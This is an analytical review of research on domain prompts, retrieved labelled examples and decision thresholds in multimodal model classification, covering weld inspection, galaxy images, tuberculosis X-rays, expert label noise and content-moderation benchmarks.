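Khvatskii and colleagues published the study in *Information Fusion* in August 2025. They asked experienced welders who teach in apprenticeship and training programmes to photograph easy, moderate and difficult welding problems. They collected a second set by searching online for images with phrases such as "weld defects" and "good welds", and kept only high-quality photographs. They also discarded 26 photographs with annotations such as "CRACK", because a model could read the answer instead of judging the weld. That left 95 photographs from the welders and 58 from the online searches.

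The same expert judged both sets for all three uses. The models were GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, a small open model.

### How WeldPrompt works

The study's domain prompt, WeldPrompt, adapts a method that had worked well for answering medical questions. It has five steps:

1. For each photograph and use, the model describes the features that could affect whether the weld is acceptable, then answers yes or no. It does this three times without any examples, and the majority answer is the baseline result.
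2. The researchers compare each answer with the expert's. They save the reasoning and answer from every run that agreed with the expert and drop the others.
3. A separate image network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar lists.
4. For the weld to be judged, a program finds the five most similar photographs in the same set, leaving out the photograph itself.
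5. The model receives those photographs with the saved reasoning and answers. It then describes and judges the new weld as in step 1, again three times.

Because only correct runs survive the second step, every answer the model sees in the last step is the expert's label for a similar weld. Using WeldPrompt therefore requires a set of photographs that an expert has already judged, as well as an instruction, and we cannot tell from its results how well written criteria would work alone. If similar welds usually get the same verdict, the model could even score well by repeating the labels it was shown.

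### GPT-4o before and after

"Positive" means acceptable here, so higher recall means the model accepts more of the welds the expert passed, and a false alarm is a bad weld the model accepts.

| | Precision: baseline → WeldPrompt | Recall: baseline → WeldPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shop floor: vehicles and boats | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Shop floor: aircraft | 0.63 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.17 |
| Shop floor: farm equipment | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
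| Online: vehicles and boats | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Online: aircraft | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.44 → 0.75 |
| Online: farm equipment | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.66 |

Khvatskii and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, d' or c, but these can be calculated from the class totals, recall and precision. For example, the expert accepted 43 shop-floor welds for vehicles and boats and rejected 52. GPT-4o's baseline recall of 0.512 means that it accepted 22 of the 43, and its precision of 0.688 means that it accepted 32 welds in all. It therefore accepted 10 of the 52 welds that the expert rejected, a false-alarm rate of 0.19. All the figures in the next table were calculated in this way, and "good" and "bad" are the expert's verdicts for that use.

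| Calculated from the published figures | Good welds accepted | Bad welds accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop floor: vehicles and boats | 22 → 28 of 43 | 10 → 12 of 52 | 0.90 → 1.12 | 0.42 → 0.17 |
| Shop floor: aircraft | 5 → 2 of 12 | 3 → 5 of 83 | 1.59 → 0.59 | 1.00 → 1.26 |
| Shop floor: farm equipment | 18 → 16 of 26 | 29 → 25 of 69 | 0.70 → 0.65 | −0.15 → 0.03 |
| Online: vehicles and boats | 22 → 23 of 35 | 4 → 3 of 23 | 1.27 → 1.53 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
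| Online: aircraft | 7 → 12 of 16 | 4 → 4 of 42 | 1.15 → 1.98 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| Online: farm equipment | 24 → 27 of 41 | 4 → 4 of 17 | 0.94 → 1.13 | 0.25 → 0.16 |

The shop-floor results are mixed. For vehicles and boats, GPT-4o became more lenient and apparently a little better at telling good welds from bad. It accepted 12 bad welds, whereas a threshold shift alone would have raised that number to about 16 at the same recall, so the evidence for better discrimination rests on about four photographs. For farm equipment, the model became slightly stricter and d' hardly changed, which looks like a threshold shift. For aircraft, it accepted fewer good welds and more bad ones. The fall in d' is large, but only 12 welds were acceptable, so each one changes recall by eight points.

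WeldPrompt's gains and losses nearly cancelled out across the three shop-floor uses. GPT-4o accepted 45 of 81 good welds and 42 of 204 bad ones without the prompt, and 46 good and 42 bad ones with it.

Online, the number of good welds accepted rose from 53 to 62 of 92, while the number of bad welds accepted fell from 12 to 11 of 82. This is consistent with better discrimination, because a more lenient threshold would have let in more bad welds too. Most of the improvement came from the aircraft welds. Among those, a threshold shift that gave the same recall would have let in about 13 bad welds, but GPT-4o accepted four.

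The study's AUC rises in five of the six rows and falls only for shop-floor aircraft, from 0.73 to 0.62. This is weaker evidence than an AUC usually provides, because each photograph's score is the average of three yes-or-no answers. If the three answers always agreed, the AUC would equal balanced accuracy, which changes with the threshold.

The paper's text is also inconsistent about farm equipment. The results section describes an overall rise in F1 on the shop-floor photographs, but the discussion describes a fall, and the tables show a fall from 0.493 to 0.478. The discussion also reports lower precision for vehicles and boats, where the tables show a small rise. The tables are more reliable than the text, since the counts rebuilt from them reproduce the paper's pooled averages.

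The same method had a different effect on LLaVA-1.6. Across the three uses, the model accepted fewer shop-floor welds with WeldPrompt (26 instead of 43) but more online welds (62 instead of 41). For online farm-equipment welds, recall rose from 0.32 to 0.56 and F1 from 0.47 to 0.69. Discrimination does not explain this gain, because the calculated d' stayed at about 1.1 while c fell from 1.02 to 0.39.

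### Why the online photographs may have gained more

Khvatskii and colleagues attribute the better online results to memory, since both models' training data probably included the same pictures or similar ones. That could explain why GPT-4o did better online even without examples. It is less clear why memory would make the examples more useful, unless they help the model retrieve what it learned about familiar pictures.

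Near-duplicates may also have given the model the right answer. Leaving out the photograph to be judged does not remove a second copy of it, or another picture of the same weld from the same guide. An image search for common phrases can easily return the photograph and its duplicate, and the retrieval step would then select the duplicate. The paper describes no check for this. Shop-floor sets can also contain repeated views of one weld, so the comparison would be more convincing if all pictures of a weld had stayed on the same side of the split.

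Image processing may also matter. In a comment on the study's published data and code, Algburi found that the software shrank every picture to fit within 512 by 512 pixels and compressed it again before the models received it. A large phone photograph would lose more detail than a small web image. Small pores may have disappeared from some pictures, in which case no prompt could have directed the models' attention to them.

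Part of the difference in precision comes from prevalence, the share of welds the expert had passed. GPT-4o's baseline precision for farm equipment was 0.86 online and 0.38 on the shop floor. The expert had passed 71% of the online welds for this use but only 27% of the shop-floor ones. With the online recall and false-alarm rate but the shop-floor prevalence, precision would be 0.48. The difference in prevalence therefore accounts for about 37 of the 47 points between the two sets.

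### The expert's tolerance and the model's starting point

The following table compares the share of welds that the expert passed with the share that GPT-4o accepted, again calculated from the published figures.

| | Expert | GPT-4o baseline | GPT-4o with WeldPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop floor: vehicles and boats | 45% | 34% | 42% |
| Shop floor: aircraft | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Shop floor: farm equipment | 27% | 49% | 43% |
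| Online: vehicles and boats | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Online: aircraft | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| Online: farm equipment | 71% | 48% | 53% |

Without WeldPrompt, GPT-4o was stricter than the expert about shop-floor welds for vehicles and boats and much more lenient about those for farm equipment. A general instruction to be stricter would have brought it closer to the expert's pass rate for farm equipment but further from it for vehicles and boats. WeldPrompt moved the pass rates for these two groups in opposite directions, so it must provide something specific to each use.

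No single scale of strictness fits all of the expert's labels. At least 17 shop-floor welds passed for vehicles and boats but failed for farm equipment, while at least six online welds failed for vehicles and boats but passed for farm equipment. An instruction such as "be more lenient about farm equipment than about boats" would therefore fit the online labels but contradict many of the shop-floor ones.

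Algburi's audit suggests a reason. The farming labels often depended on a use the expert had imagined for the part, rather than on a different tolerance for defects. About a quarter of the aircraft rejections were based on an undisclosed rule about classifying the welding process, rather than on a visible defect. A model without that rule would disagree with the expert however accurately it identified visible defects. Labelled examples could help it infer the rule, which might explain some of the online gain for aircraft. However, the shop-floor aircraft results worsened under the same method.

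The saved examples may have made GPT-4o stricter about shop-floor aircraft welds. By majority vote, its baseline had correctly accepted five of these welds and correctly rejected 80, so only about 6% of the saved verdicts would have been "acceptable", half the expert's rate. The experiments on label mix showed that such a mix can make a model answer yes less often. But this explanation does not fit the online aircraft welds, where the same calculation gives 16% and GPT-4o still accepted more.

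If a study uses only one expert, we can't tell how far its results would carry over to another. In *RealityBench*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) had six people judge whether pictures from solar installation and vehicle repair were acceptable proof of the work. Five of them agreed with the majority of the others on 76% to 92% of the pictures. The sixth, who judged only two kinds of scene, agreed on 67%. A prompt that closely imitates one inspector could therefore match a colleague less well, even on the same pictures.

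### Copying the neighbours' labels

An astronomy experiment includes two controls that the welding study lacks. Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues (2025), in *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models*, asked models to sort radio images of galaxies into two types. One type is bright at the centre with jets that fade outwards, while the other has bright spots at its outer edges. Experts had labelled all 104 test images, which were split about equally between the types.

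One prompt described the types in words, and another added the five most similar labelled images from a training set. As a control, the researchers classified each new image by a vote among those five images' labels, without a multimodal model. The vote was wrong for about 21% of the images. With the same five images in the prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B had an error rate of 16%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash just under 10%. Both models improved on the vote, but Qwen could have achieved most of its accuracy from the five labels alone, without looking at the new image.

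The other control took equal numbers of neighbours from each type, so that counting labels could not indicate the answer. Qwen's lowest error rose to about 27%, worse than the simple vote, but Gemini's was still about 11%. Qwen had apparently relied on the labels, whereas Gemini could use the images. Balancing also brings in less similar neighbours, which may have contributed to Qwen's higher error.

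Even for Gemini, the examples added little to a good description. Its best result with words alone was 14 misclassified images (13.5%), compared with 10 when it was given the neighbours. Khvatskii and colleagues did not report how well a vote among the neighbours' labels would classify the welds, which makes it much harder to tell whether GPT-4o's online gain came from judging welds or from repeating labels.

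The study also shows how fragile such gains are. Gemini's error ranged from 13.5% to 33.7% across twelve wordings that described the two types in much the same way. Changes that added no astronomical information also affected error. Under Gemini's best prompt with examples, placing the image before the question instead of after it raised error from 9.6% to 17.3%. Reordering the same examples changed Qwen's error by up to 10 points.

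With one wording that included examples, Gemini's error was 81%, far worse than guessing. The scoring program took the last type named as the answer, and Gemini often ended by saying that the galaxy was definitely not the other type. As with the refusals in the classroom study, the prompt changed the form of the answer, and the program scored it incorrectly.

Drozdova and colleagues compared these wordings on the same test images they used to report the errors. A wording picked this way as the best of a dozen will usually have a somewhat higher error on new images, because part of its advantage on the test images was due to chance.

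### When examples change more than the label count

Balanced examples can still greatly improve a model's answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using pictures that contradict what models expect, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They matched these with ordinary pictures and asked about number, colour, shape, direction or position. The examples mixed ordinary and odd pictures, with balanced labels wherever possible.

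With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points of accuracy on the odd pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the odd pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. The models could evidently already detect the unusual detail but had answered with what is typical instead.

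The smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained less, and their gains were not concentrated on the odd pictures. For questions about which way an object faces, examples made the 8-billion-parameter model 11.5 points less accurate on the odd pictures but the largest model 39.8 points more accurate. A company that develops a prompt on a large model and then switches to a smaller, cheaper one may lose the improvement or even reduce accuracy.

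Nor would all the gains carry over to ordinary use. When the largest model counted legs, the examples raised its accuracy on odd animals by 29.4 points but lowered it on normal ones by 6.3. If p is the share of odd animals, the examples help overall only when

29.4·p > 6.3·(1 − p),

that is, when p exceeds about 18%. Odd pictures made up 44% of the original test set. Among ordinary photographs of animals the share would be close to zero, and the same examples would make the counts slightly worse.

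Whether missing knowledge is the main obstacle also varies between tasks. In factory inspection, *MMR-AD* (2026) found that adding written knowledge about defects significantly improved detection, as did showing a picture of a normal part. *FORGE*, a collection of manufacturing tasks, similarly concluded that models lack domain knowledge more than the ability to connect words with what is in the picture. But Perrault and colleagues found the reverse in three kinds of scene where they could trace the errors. The models applied the written requirement consistently to what they reported seeing, but judged 75% of upright tape measures to be tilted. A clearer requirement would not have prevented most of those wrong rejections.

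### The same wording on different datasets

A wording that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) found this when it compared ten wordings on each of 16 datasets. On 12 of them, at least one wording differed significantly from the baseline. The effects were smaller in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), which tested two prompts for classifying internet memes. Scores differed by at most four points, and neither prompt was consistently better for any model.

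Domain-specific criteria can also have opposite effects on different datasets. *CARE* (2026) used language models to check medical summaries for missing information, a text task. Compared with generic criteria, criteria written for each type of document reduced the share of sentences flagged as omissions from 26.4% to 21.7% for chest X-ray reports, but raised it from 29.3% to 33.0% for doctor-patient conversations. They made little difference on two other datasets.

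The most detailed comparison concerns tuberculosis. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested four CLIP-type models on 12,200 chest X-rays from four collections. Three of the models had medical training, and OpenCLIP was a general one. Each X-ray's score depends on its similarity a to a text describing tuberculosis and its similarity b to a text describing its absence. The log-odds of tuberculosis are

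α(a − b),

where α is a positive constant that the model learned in training. The negative text therefore contributes as much to the score as the positive one. If a new negative text changes b by different amounts for different X-rays, it can re-rank them.

The main version averaged four descriptions for each class. The report version was worded like a radiologist's report, with "no radiographic evidence of pulmonary tuberculosis" as the negative text. The normal version contrasted tuberculosis with "a normal chest radiograph", which leaves out patients who have another disease. The table gives the AUC for each version, in that order.

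| | Montgomery | Shenzhen | TBX11K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.969 / 0.972 / 0.947 | 0.950 / 0.925 / 0.939 | 0.795 / 0.835 / 0.798 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.976 / 0.976 / 0.974 | 0.907 / 0.874 / 0.878 | 0.800 / 0.795 / 0.764 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.890 / 0.903 / 0.903 | 0.813 / 0.728 / 0.835 | 0.742 / 0.717 / 0.733 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.610 / 0.494 / 0.459 | 0.623 / 0.564 / 0.581 | 0.564 / 0.462 / 0.530 |

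For CheXficient, the report version was best on TBX11K and worst on Shenzhen, so a user who chose it for its results on TBX11K would have lost accuracy on Shenzhen. Across the full set of comparisons, which included two more versions, the AUC differed significantly from the main version's in 21 of 48 cases. These differences reflect changes in ranking. However, the versions also differ in phrasing and number of descriptions, among other things, so the changes can't be attributed to the negative text alone.

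The choice of patients without tuberculosis affected the results even more than the wording did. The TBX11K validation set has 800 X-rays of healthy people and 800 of people with other illnesses. Akhtar and colleagues compared each group with the same 200 tuberculosis cases, using the main version. MedSigLIP's AUC fell from 0.953 against healthy people to 0.647 against people with other illnesses, and the other three models' AUCs also fell. In another collection, CheXficient had an AUC of 0.945 for separating tuberculosis from X-rays with no abnormality, but only 0.466 for separating it from pneumonia, which is slightly worse than guessing.

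This is consistent with the models responding partly to general signs of illness. A prompt that improved a score based partly on those signs would do very well in a test with healthy controls but could fail in a clinic where most patients have a cough. Weld inspection could have the same problem if the test set contains only perfect welds and obvious failures, while the factory mostly needs help with borderline ones.

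### Taking a threshold to new data

Akhtar and colleagues also chose a threshold for each model that gave 95% recall on the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. Only 4 of the 16 results kept a recall of at least 95%. Recall in the other 12 was between 85% and 94%, so most fell only modestly short, some by no more than chance could explain.

The false alarms are more worrying. With the same fixed threshold, CheXficient's false-alarm rate was 14% on Montgomery, 24% on Shenzhen and 84% on the TBX11K validation images. Two of the four apparent successes were OpenCLIP's, and it kept its recall by labelling at least 95% of the negative X-rays as tuberculosis. When the researchers instead set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, 11 of the 16 results stayed within that rate, but recall ranged from 0% to 45%.

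Classifiers that use no prompt have the same difficulty, so wording cannot be the whole cause. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied thresholds from one X-ray collection to another. For fluid in the lungs, one classifier's recall fell from 42% to 0.8%, although its AUC was still above 0.82. For partly collapsed lung tissue, another classifier's recall rose from 50% to 70%. *Cyst-X* (2025) reports a threshold for MRI scans of pancreatic cysts that was meant to maximize recall of high-risk cases while keeping specificity at 90% or more. At one outside hospital, specificity was 92% but recall was only 12.5%.

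A prompt that asks a multimodal model to "reject only clear defects" also sets a threshold, though the user cannot see its value. Wording chosen because it gave the right balance of errors at one site may not give that balance with a different camera or different patients. Improvements in ranking are more likely to carry over. For instance, the X-ray classifiers' average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 and from 0.844 to 0.803 on the same new collection where some of their thresholds failed.

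Training on labelled images does not guarantee that gains will carry over to other datasets. Restrepo and colleagues found that training multimodal models on retinal photographs improved results on the same collection but had uneven effects on others, particularly on how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual share of positive cases. In the tuberculosis study, Akhtar and colleagues trained a conventional image classifier on TBX11K. Its AUC was 0.999 on that collection's validation images but 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. CheXficient, a model already trained on chest X-rays, had reached 0.950 on Shenzhen and 0.969 on Montgomery using written descriptions, without further training.

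## Whether matching an expert's threshold counts as an improvement

A domain prompt might only move the threshold and still make the model agree with the expert more often. Some would say such a prompt adds nothing, because the user could have set the same threshold on the model's scores without it. Others would say that an expert's standard is partly a threshold, so a model that adopts that threshold classifies more like the expert.

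### One weld for a gate or an aircraft

Suppose an inspector would pass a weld for a farm gate but reject the same weld for an aircraft. Given a photograph of the weld and a generic prompt, a model puts the probability that the weld is sound at 0.9 and answers yes, which is right for the gate but wrong for the aircraft. When the prompt says the weld is for an aircraft, the model answers no.

The prompt gives the model no new information about the weld. The user could have kept the generic prompt and required a probability of 0.7 for gates and 0.999 for aircraft. But the inspector also sees the same weld in both cases, and knowing how sure to be for each use is part of the inspector's expertise. In this case, the two sides disagree only about whether the prompt or the user should set the cut-off.

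But the inspector may have had a different reason. Suppose the photograph plainly shows one small pore, which is harmless in a gate but not in an aircraft part. The model gives a probability of 0.99 that this weld has a defect, and the same probability for a weld with a long crack, so no cut-off can pass the first weld and reject the second. The user needs a score that rises with the severity of the defect, and a prompt that produces one changes how the model ranks the welds.

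An expert's "threshold" can therefore mean how much doubt or how much damage the expert accepts. A cut-off on the probability of a defect sets how much doubt is accepted, but it sets how much damage is accepted only if the probability rises with severity. Some standards don't fit on a single scale. For example, some of the welds passed for boats but failed for farm equipment, while others did the reverse.

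### The cost rule for cut-offs

For doubt, there is a standard rule. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that a classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an image is positive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Answering yes then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and answering no has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Yes is cheaper when

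p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the cut-off is 0.5.

In a screening task, a false alarm might lead to one extra appointment, and the clinic might consider a missed disease as bad as 19 extra appointments. The clinic should then refer patients whose probability of disease is above 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with a 12% probability, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.88 extra appointments with a referral and 2.28 without one, so the clinic should refer the patient even though they are probably healthy.

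A platform deciding whether to remove a video might consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as leaving a prohibited video online. It should then remove a video only if the probability that it breaks the rules is above 80%. If that probability is 60%, removing the video has an expected harm of 1.6 (0.4 × 4) and leaving it up has an expected harm of 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so it should stay up even though it probably breaks the rules. A platform for small children might reverse those weights, which would lower the cut-off to 20%, and it would remove the same video.

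The best cut-off can also vary from item to item. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. Welds differ in the same way, since some hold up a wing and others a cabin shelf. A prompt that states what each weld is for can therefore let the model apply different cut-offs to different welds, without making it any better at telling sound welds from defective ones.

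The rule assumes the probabilities are correct. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases well, and recommends finding their cut-off by experiment. Multimodal models often have this problem. In Restrepo and colleagues' retinal tests, two models' probabilities were off by more than 0.5 on average. Users will usually have to choose the cut-off with labelled images, whether or not they write a domain prompt.

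### Setting the cut-off without a prompt

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods for text moderation in *FlexGuard*. They sorted 2,000 messages to chatbots into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. Under the strict standard, only benign messages count as safe. The moderate standard also allows the second level, and the loose standard allows the third as well.

The researchers gave general models such as GPT-5 a rubric for each standard. For specialised moderation models, they instead used separate labelled messages to tune a cut-off on the probability of "unsafe". Their own model, FlexGuard, gives each message a severity score from 0 to 100, and the user picks the cut-off. The table gives F1 with "unsafe" as the positive answer. The first row is calculated from the shares of unsafe messages, which are 50%, 37.5% and 25%.

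| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every message (calculated) | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5, rubric in the prompt | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Doubao-1.8, rubric in the prompt | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned cut-off | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| LlamaGuard3, tuned cut-off | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| FlexGuard, cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-off | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

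Ding and colleagues interpret the drop in Qwen3Guard's F1 from 83.0 to 67.1 as a failure to adapt. Part of the drop occurs because a high F1 is harder to maintain when fewer messages are unsafe. LlamaGuard3's strict score is the same as it would get by flagging every message, which is probably what its tuned cut-off did.

Comparisons within a column are safer. Qwen3Guard with a tuned cut-off beat both prompted models under the strict standard but lost to both under the loose one. A likely reason is that its score reflects how likely a message is to be unsafe, while the loose standard depends on how serious the message is.

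Training results support this explanation. When the researchers trained a Qwen3-8B model only on safe and unsafe labels and tuned its cut-offs, its F1 averaged 64.3 over the three standards. The same base model averaged 77.9 after training on severity scores. A cut-off can therefore replace a prompt if the model produces a score on the right scale. A user who receives only a written yes or no has no such score. They could ask for a severity rating instead, but explaining the scale would require a domain prompt.

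### Skill, tolerance and noise in expert labels

The case for matching an expert's threshold assumes that the threshold is worth matching. An expert's labels reflect both skill (how well the expert separates positives from negatives) and tolerance (where the expert sets the threshold). They also contain noise (errors the expert might not repeat on a second look).

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separated skill from tolerance among radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The radiologists received comparable patients, so differences in their diagnosis rates came from the radiologists themselves. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if only tolerance had differed. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions.

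A smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, found a similar pattern among six examiners who judged whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. The two with the lowest d', 0.83 and 0.97, were also the only two with a negative c, meaning they leaned towards "malignant". A prompt that made a model match their rate of positive answers would copy the bias of the weakest examiners.

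Matching an expert's threshold is easier to justify in tuberculosis screening. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), radiologists in India generally had lower recall and fewer false alarms than those in the United States. The researchers suggest that Indian radiologists avoid sending too many people for further tests because the disease is common there, while American radiologists try to prevent outbreaks. Both groups fell close to the ROC curve of the computer system being tested, which suggests that they differed mainly in their tolerance for false alarms. A hospital in either country could reasonably want a model to use the local threshold.

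Changing the cut-offs alone can make a program match experts more closely. *CoRSAI* (2021) describes a program that measured how much of each lung COVID-19 had damaged and converted that share into a severity class. The cut-offs that best reproduced each radiologist's classes varied greatly between radiologists. Fitting the cut-offs to the whole panel did not improve the program's measurement of the damage, but the program then outperformed every radiologist in the study, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

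How much a prompt can help also depends on whether experts share a standard. In *CheXthought* (2026), two or more readers labelled each of 22,712 chest X-rays. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for air around the lung but only 0.30 for pneumonia. Some of this disagreement is stable. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with one another's. A prompt could in principle capture a radiologist's stable habits, but it can't predict random errors.

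Random errors also make real improvements look smaller. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the expert mislabels a share e of each at random. If H is recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

measured (H − F) = (1 − 2e) × true (H − F).

With e = 10%, a prompt that raises balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 appears to raise it from 0.66 to 0.74. A perfect model would score only 0.90.

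Systematic errors in the labels can change which model looks better. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet images covering 625 kinds of everyday objects and animals. About 14% of the original labels were wrong. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and PaliGemma 2's from 37.1% to 47.9%. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on the original labels, stayed at about 90%. On images where the single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o scored 38% and EVA-02 27%, apparently because EVA-02 had learned some of the old errors.

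Part of the overall rise comes from more generous scoring. Kisel and colleagues accept any of several labels when an image shows several objects, and any answer when no label fits. They also re-examined single-label images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. In about half of these, annotators who saw GPT-4o's answer without knowing its source adopted it as the label or added it to the existing one. Seeing the answer may have influenced them, but the result suggests that some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the labels. Tuning a prompt to agree with flawed labels could make a model worse.

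### Prompts that learn one person's reading

Even careful experts may apply the same codebook differently. In *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders labelled messages to AI companion chatbots and agreed on how intimate a message was only 34.8% of the time. The researchers then tuned a separate prompt on each coder's labels. In each round, a language model examined the current prompt's errors and wrote rules to correct them. The table gives accuracy on 35 messages not used in tuning, averaged over three runs.

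| | Agreement with coder A | Agreement with coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned on A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Prompt tuned on B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

If the added rules had only clarified the codebook, both prompts should have done about equally well against either coder. Instead, each prompt came to reflect its own coder's reading of the codebook. The untuned prompt agreed with A on 52.2% of messages and with B on 54.9%, though on somewhat different test messages, so tuning on A probably reduced agreement with B. The sample is small, and accuracy doesn't show whether the rules moved the borders between levels or changed how the messages were ranked. Either way, a report that the tuned prompt "matches experts" would be misleading unless it named the coder.

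The official standard may not match even the decisions of the experts who wrote it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two experts who had spent six months writing a codebook for transcripts of tutoring sessions. Language models that followed this codebook agreed with the experts' joint labels 57.8% of the time. The researchers also had experts label cases on which several models disagreed and explain their reasons, and a language model used their responses to revise an early draft of the codebook. Models that followed the revised draft agreed with the joint labels 64.9% of the time. The experts evidently relied on rules that they had not written down clearly enough for the models, so a user who pastes an official standard into a prompt may leave out some of the rules that experts use.

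### Content moderation, where policy sets the line

In content moderation, the organisation chooses the standard, so matching its threshold is a legitimate goal. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,500 social media videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The videos concerned drugs and alcohol, death and war, or content for children, which alcohol brands may be legally required to avoid. Professional reviewers had labelled 823 of the videos as positive. Each model was told to act as an expert moderator and answer a set of yes-or-no questions from the policy, and one yes made the video positive. The counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates for each category.

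| | Precision | Recall | Misses (calculated) | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 143 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 125 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 19 | 154 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 39 | 117 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 116 | 105 |

The Gemini models favoured recall and the GPT models precision. From these counts, GPT-4o has a d' of about 2.4 and a c of 0.27, and Gemini 2.0 Flash has a d' of about 2.7 and a c of −0.62. The two models therefore differ more in threshold (c) than in discrimination (d'). The study did not compare the policy questions with a generic prompt, so it cannot show what they contributed.

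Levi and colleagues suggest comparing the models by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Gemini 2.0 Flash found about 124 more positive videos than GPT-4o and raised about 107 more false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a false alarm is over 1.2 times as bad as a miss. But 55% of the test videos were positive. In a feed where only 5% are, Gemini would be the better choice only if a miss were about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

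Thresholds also affect estimates of how much harmful content exists. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of 13 kinds of harm. The model flagged more videos in Italy than in France for every age group. Correcting for its precision and recall in each country reversed the order for 40-year-olds, with estimates of about 49% in France and 38% in Italy. The correction is uncertain because it relies on 100 labelled videos per country and the model's overall kappa with native speakers was only 0.42.

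Policies differ in kind as well as in strictness. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested text models on three criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intent criterion but not the instructions criterion, because it contains no method. A detailed, neutral account of a method could do the reverse, so no cut-off on a single scale of harmfulness can satisfy both criteria.

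The models often failed to tell the intent and instructions criteria apart. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, all four models were at least 90% accurate against the original labels, which combine several criteria. On texts in that set where the two criteria required different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right 17% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%, Llama 3.1 6% and Qwen2.5 15%. Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time. All four models did better on the other three datasets, where they got both right 22% to 53% of the time. The correct answers for each criterion came from rules applied to another language model's scores. In a check of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with those answers 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions.

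In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases. All but three of the images were acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical education policy allows nudity in a medical context, while a family policy prohibits it everywhere. A model gets credit on the policy-shift score in the table only when it correctly changes its answer for the same image.

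| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Humans | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

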